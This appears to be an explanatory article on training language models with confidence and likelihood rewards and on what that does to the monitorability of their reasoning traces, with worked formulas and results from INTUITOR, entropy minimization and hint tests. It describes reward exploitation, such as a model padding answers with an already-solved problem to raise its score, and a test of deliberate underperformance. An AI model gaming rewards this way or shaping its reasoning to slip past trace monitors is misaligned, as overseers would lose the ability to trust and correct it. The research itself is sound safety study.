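# Rewarding language models for confident reasoning, and what it does to the monitoring of their reasoning

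## Basic concepts of confidence rewards and reasoning-trace monitoring

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring what it writes and making the high-scoring texts more likely. In most training for reasoning, the score depends on whether the final answer matches a known solution or the program passes its tests. A confidence reward is instead computed from the probabilities that the model gave its own words, without checking the answer, and it rises as the model becomes more confident in those words. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trace the interest in such rewards to a shortage of verified answers. Human experts are expensive, and where models match or surpass them, reliable answers become hard to get at all.

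The same models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers have come to rely on reading it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitoring system reads the model's reasoning and actions whenever outside customers run the model with tools. It therefore matters whether reasoning is still useful for monitoring after a reward has made the model more confident in it.

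### Probabilities, log-probability and entropy

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers call a model in training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over all the texts it might write.

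The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from all the text before it. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make a passage with probability 0.36. Over thousands of tokens, the product becomes extremely small, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. In this example, the logarithms are −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, and their sum, −1.02, is the passage's log-probability. A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable passage.

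Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are over the possible next tokens at one step, and it doesn't depend on which token the model then draws. It is calculated as H = −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of four tokens at 0.25 each, the entropy is 1.39, the highest possible for four. With one token at 0.97 and the others at 0.01, it is 0.17. Low entropy means high confidence, but it doesn't measure whether the likely token is correct. In the second example, the entropy would be 0.17 whether the model put 0.97 on "Canberra" or on "Sydney" as the capital of Australia.

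A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the trace changes the probabilities of the possible answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes the trace as working memory. In the Transformer, which nearly all leading models use, information moves up through a fixed number of layers and can return to the lower layers only through tokens the model has already written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point.

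### The reinforcement-learning update

Pretraining raises the log-probability of text that people wrote, with equal weight on every token. Reinforcement learning instead trains on the model's own outputs and weights each by its score. A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath et al., 2024) describes it in full. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and each response gets a reward. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

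Suppose the model writes eight responses, two of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO applies a response's advantage to every token in it, so it reinforces a muddled paragraph in a correct solution as much as the step that solved the problem.

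With a correctness reward, if all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Confidence rewards are continuous and almost never tie, so a group of eight wrong responses still produces an update, which favours the most confident one. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small gaps, so scores that run from 0.30 to 0.31 can produce advantages as big as scores that run from 0.1 to 0.9.

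To keep the model near its starting point, the trainer subtracts a second term from the objective, equal to β times the KL divergence between the policy and a frozen reference copy. This divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an output and the reference's. An output that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference contributes 2.3. The penalty grows without limit as the reference's probability for an output approaches zero, which discourages gibberish that happens to score well. The trainer chooses β, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference.

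### Where the reward comes from

The update works the same way for any reward. In the table, *z* is the trace, *a* is the model's answer, and *a\** is a known answer.

| Reward | What the trainer computes | Needs *a\**? | Route to the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 if *a* matches *a\**, otherwise 0 | Yes | Through the answer |
| Confidence | For example, average negative entropy over all tokens of *z* and *a* | No | Direct, in most versions |
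| Majority vote | 1 if *a* is the commonest answer in the group, otherwise 0 | No | Through the answer |
| Likelihood | Probability of *a\** given the question and *z*, or its logarithm | Yes | Through the answer |

He et al. list several formulas for confidence rewards, including negative entropy, the probability of the full output, the log of that probability, and self-certainty, which is the average divergence of the model's next-token distributions from the uniform distribution. These four use every token the model writes. Since a trace is usually far longer than the answer, nearly all of the score comes from the trace. RLSF, another method on their list, uses only the answer and measures the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at each position.

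Some methods use entropy or confidence to adjust training but keep a correctness check. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) classifies them as assisted forms of correctness training rather than as confidence rewards. When these methods improve results, the gain may come entirely from the correctness check.

Rewards based on agreement among samples use a majority vote in place of an answer key. If five of eight responses end in 42, those five get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0, whether or not 42 is right. The method needs answers that a program can extract and compare, so it suits mathematics better than essays. The reward does not depend on how the model reached 42, although one variant, CoVo, also scores the consistency of the intermediate steps. He et al. group voting and confidence together as "intrinsic" rewards, and argue that both sharpen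 a model, meaning that they shift probability towards outputs that were already likely.

Likelihood rewards require a known answer but not a program that checks responses against it. In *RLPR* (2025), the trainer samples a response from the model, replaces its answer with the reference answer while keeping the reasoning, and measures the probability of each token in the reference answer. A trace scores well if it makes the reference answer likely.

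In its plain form, this reward is a less noisy version of the correctness reward. If a model that has written a certain trace would then give exactly the reference answer 30% of the time, the likelihood reward for that trace is 0.3. The correctness reward would be 1 or 0 on any one try and 0.3 on average. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two versions of the likelihood reward, probability and log-probability, behave differently on long answers. If a reference answer has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, its probability is below one in a billion, which is too small to learn from, while its log-probability is a usable −21. RLPR avoids the same difficulty by averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, since a single unexpected synonym can make the product very small.

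The gradient in the likelihood update has two parts, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues write out for the logarithmic version. One part raises the probability of traces that make the reference answer likely. The other is ordinary supervised training, which teaches the model to give the reference answer after whatever trace it has written. The reward can therefore rise without any improvement in the reasoning.

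A reward based only on the answer still changes the reasoning trace, because the advantage applies to every token. But it favors particular wording in the trace only when that wording helps the answer. Korbak and colleagues compare traces trained this way to a network's internal activations, which training also shapes only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. The argument for leaving traces unscored starts from this point. Most confidence rewards score the words of the trace itself, so they shape its wording directly.

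### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is the degree to which a human or automated overseer can detect some property of the model's behaviour by reading the trace. Discussions of AI oversight often conflate the two. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) treat faithfulness as the link between the computation and the trace, and monitorability as the link between the trace and output and the monitor's verdict.

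Faithfulness and monitorability can fail independently. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a faithful trace written in French, which a monitor that knows no French cannot read. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), from the same OpenAI team, gives the opposite example, in which a model doing long multiplication skips the step 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is then an incomplete record of the computation, but any monitor that can multiply can still follow it.

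That second case is why an incomplete trace can still be useful. An overseer usually needs one fact, such as whether the model cheated on the tests, rather than the whole computation. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* recommends treating the trace less as the model's account of itself and more as a scratchpad, a tool for tasks that need memory or planning. If a harmful plan is too long for the model to carry out without notes, parts of the plan should be in the notes. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They distinguish it from propensity, where the model could do the task without writing out its reasoning but tends to write it anyway. Propensity is weaker protection, since training can remove it without reducing the model's ability.

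Li and colleagues tested separately whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful and whether a monitor can judge it. They had an open model, DeepSeek-14B, analyse code for security flaws, then suppressed an internal direction associated with identifying a vulnerability. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. The result is weak evidence (p = 0.051) that the stated reasoning reflected something inside the model that affected its verdict. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses, using the code, the trace and the reference answer. It matched the human grade 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. The jury had the information it needed and still misjudged, so its poor performance does not prove that the reasoning was unfaithful.

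Measurements of faithfulness and monitorability on the same models are more informative. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with rewards for correct answers and pressure to write shorter traces. They measured faithfulness by testing whether a trace helps another model predict the trained model's answer to a related question. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, while monitorability mostly held up. Faithfulness fell mainly because traces and answers became inconsistent. For example, one model's traces still named a patient's glucose level as the main risk factor for diabetes, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. The result shows that the two properties can change separately, but it leaves open how confidence training affects either one, because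 none of these models had a confidence reward.

### The hint test and the g-mean squared score

A monitor can miss a case of the behavior it looks for, or flag a clean case. The usual score for monitorability, g-mean squared, is the share of such behavior caught times the share of clean cases cleared. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Guessing by coin flip scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0.

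Guan and colleagues chose g-mean squared because models misbehave at different rates, and more familiar measures, such as accuracy, shift with the rate. If 5% of responses involve cheating, a monitor that never raises a flag is 95% accurate but has a g-mean squared of 0.

To compute the score, researchers need to know whether something influenced the model's answer, which they can't observe directly. In the hint test, they find out by experiment. They ask the model a multiple-choice question many times, then repeat this with an added line such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is D." If the model now picks D more often, the hint caused the increase. A monitor reads each trace and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. It also reads traces from the runs without the hint, but researchers tell it the hint was there so that its instructions are the same in both cases.

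*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025), an early test of reasoning-trace monitoring, measured how often models' traces mentioned a hint the models had used. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The questions did not require written reasoning, so the models had little need to write the hint down.

Computing a g-mean squared score from this test requires a correction, because the model would have chosen D in some cases even without the hint. In Guan and colleagues' worked example, the model picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint must therefore account for at least 0.60 of the 0.85, or 71% of the D answers. On the half of the score that measures catching these cases, a monitor that flags at least 71% of the D answers gets 1, and one that flags 60% gets 0.60 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.85.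 The correction is generous, because the model in the example actually follows the hint in 94% of its D answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the true cases and still get 1.

Monitorability is also hard to measure when effects are small. With about 30 runs per condition, some hints appear to have an effect by chance, and the monitor is then marked down for missing an influence that never existed. In one OpenAI training run, monitorability on a test of deliberate underperformance seemed to fall late in training. When the team selected questions using some of the runs and scored them using the rest, too few questions with a real effect remained for a reliable score.

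Different kinds of trace can also produce a low score. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used medical questions with a hint such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". Under the heaviest compression, Qwen3-4B's g-mean squared fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Its traces often still mentioned the colleagues, but as people who happened to agree with a clinical argument. The larger Qwen3-8B more often left out the hint altogether.

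Trace length complicates any comparison between models. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable and that longer traces were generally easier to monitor. By September 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported lower trace monitorability than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter and less informative traces. A reward that shortens traces could lower the score in the same way, without teaching the model to hide anything. Comparing traces of equal length is not enough to correct for this, because in the medical test Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the drop tracked how much training had shortened a model's traces rather than their final length.

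## The case for rewarding a model's confidence in its own reasoning

Language models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. Where that tendency is strong enough, a trainer can use confidence as a rough substitute for an answer key. The trainer samples several responses to a question and reinforces the ones in which the model was most confident in its words, which should reinforce correct responses more often than wrong ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident.

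The reward only helps if, among several responses to the same question, the confident ones are more often correct. Some of the evidence linking confidence to correctness compares different questions instead, and finds that models are less confident on hard or unfamiliar problems than on easy ones. GRPO subtracts the average score for each question, so this difference doesn't affect the update. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, cite earlier work that does compare answers to the same question. It found that self-certainty was good at picking the best of many candidate answers, and got better as the number of candidates grew.

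Confidence rewards also don't require verified answers, which are in short supply. Unlike a majority vote, they work for programming, where two correct programs rarely match word for word. Zhao and colleagues add that models will need such rewards once their work becomes too hard for people to evaluate.

That last argument goes beyond the experiments. Researchers can measure accuracy only on problems with known answers, so they can't show directly that confidence tracks correctness on problems nobody can check. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the method works only if the model already puts useful probability on good solutions and its confidence correlates with correctness on the kind of problem in question. Supporters mostly accept these conditions and present confidence training as a way to draw out abilities from pretraining rather than teach new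 ones.

### Four measures of confidence

In the table, p_t(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v at step t, and y_t is the token it then draws. T is the number of tokens in the response and V is the size of the vocabulary. The logarithms are natural, so entropy is measured in nats.

| Measure | Formula | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Π_t p_t(y_t) | Shrinks with each token |
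| Sequence log-probability | Σ_t log p_t(y_t) | Falls with each token |
| Negative token entropy | −Σ_t H_t, where H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v) | Falls with each uncertain token |
| Self-certainty | −(1/(T·V)) Σ_t Σ_v log(V·p_t(v)) | Averaged out |

Agarwal and colleagues add up the entropy over the whole response, as in the table. Other methods divide by the number of tokens, so that a long response isn't penalized just for its length.

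Sequence probability and its logarithm rank responses in the same order, but GRPO computes very different advantages from them. The probabilities of two long responses can easily differ by a factor of a million, so with raw probability as the reward, the most probable response in a group gets nearly all of the positive advantage. Taking the logarithm turns these ratios into differences, which spreads the positive advantage over more of the responses.

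A vocabulary of four tokens shows how entropy and self-certainty differ. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, entropy is 0.94 nats and self-certainty is 0.43. With 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, entropy falls to 0.17 and self-certainty rises to 2.08, both of which indicate greater confidence. The measures differ in how they treat very unlikely tokens. Entropy multiplies the logarithm of each probability by the probability itself, so a very unlikely token adds almost nothing to it. Self-certainty weights every token equally, so a very unlikely token can raise it a lot, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. If the probabilities change to 0.97, 0.0298, 0.0001 and 0.0001, entropy falls only from 0.17 to 0.14, while self-certainty roughly doubles, from 2.08 to 4.10.

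Qwen2.5, the family of open models used in most of these experiments, has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so self-certainty mostly measures how little probability the model gives to tokens it would almost never write. Self-certainty has no upper limit, whereas entropy cannot fall below zero.

Like entropy, self-certainty doesn't depend on which token the model draws at the current step. If responses were one token long, every response in a group would get the same score and the model would learn nothing from GRPO. In reinforcement learning, these rewards therefore favour wording that makes the rest of the text easy to predict. Sequence log-probability also rewards choosing the likelier token at each step. A trainer can instead lower the entropy directly, without a reward, by adjusting the weights to narrow each next-token distribution along a sampled response.

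### INTUITOR

Zhao and colleagues' method, INTUITOR, is GRPO with self-certainty in place of the correctness reward. In the main runs, the model receives a problem from the 7,500 in the MATH training set, with instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, and writes seven responses. The trainer averages self-certainty over the tokens of each response and uses that average as the response's reward in an otherwise ordinary GRPO update with a KL penalty. The updated model then writes and scores the next batch. Each update covers 128 problems, so 58 updates make about one pass through the data.

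For comparison, they trained the same models with a correctness reward under the same settings. They tested the models' mathematics on MATH500 and their programming, which was not part of this training, on LiveCodeBench. The scores are percentages.

| Model | MATH500: before | Correctness | INTUITOR | LiveCodeBench: before | Correctness | INTUITOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
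| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 22.0 | 29.6 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

In mathematics, INTUITOR scored close to the correctness reward on every model and slightly above it on the largest. A majority-vote reward also did well without labels, reaching 63.6% on MATH500 with the 3B model.

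The programming result for the 3B model drew the most attention, because training on mathematics with INTUITOR raised its score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the correctness reward lowered it slightly. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to the reward covering the whole response, which encouraged the model to explain its plan before writing code. Their sample outputs also show a more basic change. On one problem, the untrained model returned the blank template it was supposed to fill in, and it still did so after 20 updates of INTUITOR. It began to reason at update 30 and had a correct solution at update 40. The correctness-trained model also returned a blank template on one of their examples.

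The advantage in programming is also fragile. INTUITOR's LiveCodeBench score was 8.1% with no KL penalty and 9.0% with a very small one, both below the untrained model's score. Its MATH500 score stayed between 59.8% and 61.8% across all four penalty settings. At 7B and 14B, models trained with the two rewards scored within a point of each other in programming.

The 3B model learned faster at first with INTUITOR than with the correctness reward, scoring 61.8% on MATH500 after ten updates, compared with 59.6%. But the INTUITOR-trained model's score did not improve over the remaining 48 updates, ending at 61.2%, while the correctness-trained model reached 63.6%.

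Training could also have made the model equally sure of everything, which would have made the reward useless. Zhao and colleagues checked this by comparing the self-certainty of correct and incorrect responses on MATH500. Self-certainty rose overall, but the scores of correct and incorrect responses were further apart after INTUITOR than after training that rewarded correct answers. This result is about how self-certainty ranks responses, and it doesn't show whether a model that appears 90% sure is right 90% of the time.

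### Frozen and updated scorers

A model can also raise its score without solving the problem any better. To test for this, Zhao and colleagues ran INTUITOR with two scorers. In one run, a frozen copy of the original model computed each response's self-certainty. In the other, the model being trained scored its own responses, as in the main experiments.

Around the 100th update, the model with the frozen scorer learned to add an extra, already solved problem to its answers. Such text is presumably easy to predict, so it raised the average. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The self-scoring run stayed stable, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that a scorer that changes along with the model prevents this kind of exploitation.

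The paper's larger runs suggest that updating the scorer during training helps, but that the run also needs suitable settings. Qwen2.5-7B already tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and INTUITOR with its original settings made this worse, even though the model was scoring itself. A simpler system prompt, a lower learning rate and more responses per question fixed the problem, though much longer runs can still collapse.

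The choice of measure also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded low entropy in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already repeated itself often, the model soon wrote the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. (The formula they print for this reward has its sign reversed, but a reward for low entropy would produce such repetition.) The 3B model did better. Over two passes through the data, its performance peaked at about the same level under either reward. It then stayed level with self-certainty but declined steadily with low entropy, and the low-entropy model's responses grew longer.

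Log-probability failed in both forms. The plain sum made responses shorter and shorter, as would be expected, since each added token lowers the sum. The per-token average encouraged overlong responses, because a model can raise its average by adding predictable text. Even self-certainty led to collapse when the trainer optimised it directly instead of using it to weight responses.

### Entropy minimization

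Agarwal and colleagues had better results with entropy. They compared several ways to lower a model's entropy, using about 60,000 unlabeled mathematics and programming prompts. In the fine-tuning version, the model writes one response per prompt, and training directly lowers the entropy at each token. The reinforcement-learning version samples four responses and rewards either negative token entropy or sequence log-probability.

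Fine-tuning raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, from 24.9% to 40.2% on five mathematics tests. From the same starting model, the average reached 41.6% with the log-probability reward and 42.9% with the token-entropy reward. With a correctness reward, GRPO reached 42.1% and RLOO, a similar algorithm, reached 43.9%. Fine-tuning used less than a tenth of the computation of the reinforcement-learning methods.

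The programming gains were smaller. The average score rose from 22.3% to 22.8% with fine-tuning and to 27.0% with the token-entropy reward, compared with 25.4% for GRPO and 27.5% for RLOO. Entropy training beat GRPO on LeetCode problems, but GRPO scored below the starting model there. Agarwal and colleagues also used a validation set to decide when to stop each reinforcement-learning run. This helps when a method's accuracy can peak early, but in a field without known answers, a trainer would need another signal for when to stop.

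Their third version involves no training. At each step, the program adjusts the model's raw scores for the next token in 5 to 15 small steps that lower the entropy, stopping at a set floor. It then draws a token as usual. The most likely token always remains the most likely, though the order of the others can change. With this method, Qwen2.5-32B went from 4.6% to 10.7% on the full problems in SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, where the older GPT-4o scored 9.2%. Each problem is worth about 1.5 points, so the model solved roughly four more problems. On the 7B instruction-tuned model, lowering the sampling temperature (which makes likely tokens likelier) did slightly better in mathematics, 43.3% against 42.0%. Still, any gain without a change in the weights supports the proponents' view that the model already had the ability.

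Agarwal and colleagues also report cases where the method fails. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correctness reward raised the MATH score from 40.6% to 52.0%, while the two entropy rewards raised it only to 41.0% and 41.6%. They suggest that Llama lacked some useful reasoning habits before training, which made its confidence a poor guide. In another task, the model predicts a person's values in a new situation from statements about that person. Accuracy was 65.9% before training and 66.0% to 66.3% after.

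RENT also rewards low token entropy. In its experiments, lower entropy correlated most strongly with accuracy near the end of the response, especially in the tokens of the final answer, and there was little correlation for early tokens. If that holds generally, a reward averaged over a long trace gives most of its weight to tokens where the model's confidence is only weakly related to correctness. This is a reason to score only the answer, as RLSF does.

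### One prompt and ten steps

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the most extreme result in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem for ten steps, directly lowering its average token entropy. Its score rose from 53.0% to 78.8% on MATH500 and from 44.1% to 70.3% on AMC23, a set of competition problems. Models that other groups had trained with correctness rewards on thousands of problems scored between 76.8% and 83.8% on MATH500.

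The problem asks for the wind speed that would put 32 pounds of pressure on a sail. Gao and colleagues describe it as unlabeled, and the training itself never uses the answer. But they chose it by looking for problems that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others, which they could only know by checking its answers. (The dataset's answer is 12.8 miles per hour. The correct one is about 12.7.)

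They acknowledge that the method is unstable. Changing only the random seed could change the average mathematics score by as much as a factor of two. They trained at a temperature of 0.5 partly because its greater variance gave a higher best result, so 78.8% is closer to a peak than to what a trainer should expect from one run. Accuracy also began to drop after about ten steps, while entropy was still falling.

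Other models gained much less or got worse. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 49.0% to 42.6% on MATH500, though its average over six tests rose by about a point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training, fell from 50.3% to 49.8% on the same average. A model that had just finished correctness training fell from 49.3% to 44.5%. Gao and colleagues conclude that entropy minimization reshapes a model's distribution rather than teaching it anything, which would explain why the gains come within ten steps and then stop.

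### Better reasoning or better formatting

A critic could accept all of these scores and still doubt that the models reason better, because some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B began at 0.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. INTUITOR raised its score to 71.1%, but the model is unlikely to have learned arithmetic in 58 updates. Qwen3-14B began at 48.0% on GSM8K but 79.4% on the much harder MATH500, which suggests that it had trouble finishing or presenting its answers. After training, it scored 86.4% on GSM8K and 83.4% on MATH500. The four-point gain on MATH500 is a better guide to any change in its reasoning than the 38-point gain on GSM8K.

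Starting scores also vary from one study to another. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* covers seven popular papers, three of them on confidence rewards, and argues that most of them greatly understated how good the models were before training. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly evaluated. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score on MATH500 is 43.8% in Agarwal and colleagues' work, 53.0% in Gao and colleagues', and 64.3% in the critique. Agarwal and colleagues reached 70.8% with the token-entropy reward, which is a gain of 27 points from their own starting score but 6.5 points from the critique's. The smaller figure may understate the gain, since a better evaluation could raise the trained model's score too. A fair test would run both models through the same improved evaluation.

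A similar mismatch affects EMPO, a method from *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* that groups responses by meaning and rewards those in the larger groups. It raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Zhao and colleagues measured the same model at 49.7% before any training, using the test's original prompt format. INTUITOR raised that to 51.4% and the correctness reward to 51.1%, so correctness rewards evidently also produce larger gains when the starting score is low.

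It is hard to tell what caused a gain in Qwen's mathematics models, because almost anything improves them. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that rewarding correct answers added 24.6 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box added 19.8, and random rewards added 15.8. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang reproduced a result in which training the 1.5B version only to raise its entropy, the opposite of what Agarwal and Gao did, lifted its MATH-500 score from 39.8% to 63.8%. Agarwal and colleagues note that this kind of training eventually collapses. Still, if either raising or lowering entropy can add more than 20 points to these models' scores, greater confidence can't be the whole explanation.

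The better evidence for confidence rewards comes from models that gain less from arbitrary rewards. Interconnects reports that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B did not share Qwen's large gains from such rewards. Zhao and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of nearly the same models. INTUITOR raised Llama's MATH500 score by 4.0 points and OLMo's by 7.0, while the correctness reward raised them by 5.8 and 7.2. OLMo's training data is also public, which makes it easier to check whether the model had seen the test problems. When Zhao and colleagues gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-3B, its performance got much worse, so INTUITOR's gains on that model did not come merely from further training.

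A later version of the one-shot work, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, deals with memorised test problems more directly. The researchers pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data with test material removed, and still found substantial gains in mathematics, logic and programming. This rules out memorised answers as the cause, but a newly pretrained model may still have a lot to learn about formatting, which could explain some of the gains.

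Learning to write complete, coherent answers may itself be valuable if correctness training follows. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass with INTUITOR and then one pass with the correctness reward, and it reached 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with the correctness reward alone. Averaging the two advantages within a single pass gave 63.2%, slightly worse than one pass with the correctness reward. Gao and colleagues also found that order matters. Correctness training after entropy minimization brought steady gains, while entropy minimization after correctness training made the model steadily worse.

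## The case for training reasoning as a hidden variable that explains the answer

Confidence rewards don't use the correct answer in training, but another group of methods, including those with likelihood rewards, does. Many datasets pair questions with answers but leave out the reasoning in between. Proponents of these methods therefore treat the reasoning as a hidden variable, an unrecorded step that would explain how the answer follows from the question. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues point out in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) that this makes training for reasoning a problem of learning from incomplete data, for which statisticians already have many methods.

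### The probability of an answer over all traces

Let x be the question, z a trace and y the known answer. The model can reach y through many different traces, so its total probability of giving y is a sum over all of them:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

Here p(z|x) is the probability that the model writes trace z, and p(y|x,z) is the probability that it then answers y. The total over all traces, p(y|x), is called the marginal probability. *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that majority voting estimates this probability. Over many samples, the share of responses that end in y approaches p(y|x).

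Training should raise log p(y|x), so the trainer needs its gradient, the direction in which to change the model. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity inside divided by that quantity. The derivative of each product in the sum is the product itself times the derivative of its logarithm. Together, these two rules give

∇ log p(y|x) = Σ_z [p(z|x) · p(y|x,z) / p(y|x)] · [∇ log p(z|x) + ∇ log p(y|x,z)]

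By Bayes' rule, the first bracket is the posterior p(z|x,y), the probability that the model wrote trace z given that it went on to answer y. The exact update is therefore an average over this posterior. It raises the probability of the traces most likely to have led to the right answer, and the probability of giving that answer after them.

Sampling from the posterior is hard because a language model writes from left to right. As Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) explain in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, a model can compute p(z|x) · p(y|x,z) for a finished trace. But to sample a trace from the posterior, it would need the probability of each token given an answer that comes later, and that probability depends on every way the trace could continue.

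The simplest way around this is to sample traces without showing the model the answer and keep those that reach it. If the model answers correctly once in 500 attempts, each usable trace takes 500 samples on average. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, treat the model's own correct traces as the ideal training material. When there are almost none, they let the model continue from the opening of a reference solution. A longer opening makes success more likely, but more of the trace is then text the model would not have written itself. They show that the best opening is roughly the one that maximises the product of the probability of a new correct ending and the negative log-probability of the omitted part of the reference solution.

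### A worked example with two traces

Suppose the model writes one of two traces for a question, A or B, each half the time. After A it gives the right answer with probability 0.9, and after B with probability 0.1. The marginal probability of the right answer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. Given the right answer, the posterior probability of A is 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9, and that of B is 0.1. The exact update therefore gives A nine times as much weight as B.

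Several methods avoid the posterior by averaging log p(y|x,z) over traces as the model ordinarily writes them. In the example, the average is (−0.11 − 2.30) ÷ 2 = −1.20. An average of logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so −1.20 is a lower bound on −0.69. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gap between the two figures is the KL divergence between the model's ordinary distribution of traces and the posterior. Here it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51.

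A variational lower bound generalizes this. The trainer may draw traces from any distribution q, average log p(y|x,z) over them, and subtract the KL divergence between q and the model's ordinary distribution over traces. The bound is exact if q is the posterior. In the example, the average is then −0.33 and the divergence is 0.37, and subtracting before rounding gives −0.69.

The gap also affects what training encourages. If the model gave the right answer with probability 0.5 after either trace, the marginal would still be 0.5, but the average log-probability would rise from −1.20 to −0.69. At equal accuracy, training on the simple bound therefore favours a model whose answer doesn't depend on its trace. Under log-probability rewards, traces sometimes nearly disappear.

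### Early methods for sampling from the posterior

The first methods, now mainly of historical interest, tried to collect traces that fit the answer. In *STaR* (2022), a model sees a few worked examples and then writes a trace and an answer for each training question. The trainer keeps the traces that reach the right answer. For the other questions, the model gets the right answer as a hint and writes a trace that leads to it. The trainer fine-tunes the model on both sets of traces and repeats the process.

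STaR needs a model that already succeeds more often than chance, and it failed with GPT-2 even on arithmetic. When questions have few possible answers, many poor traces survive the filter, because bad reasoning reaches the right answer to a yes-or-no question about half the time. STaR remains a common baseline. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes it as putting accuracy first, often making calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy) much worse.

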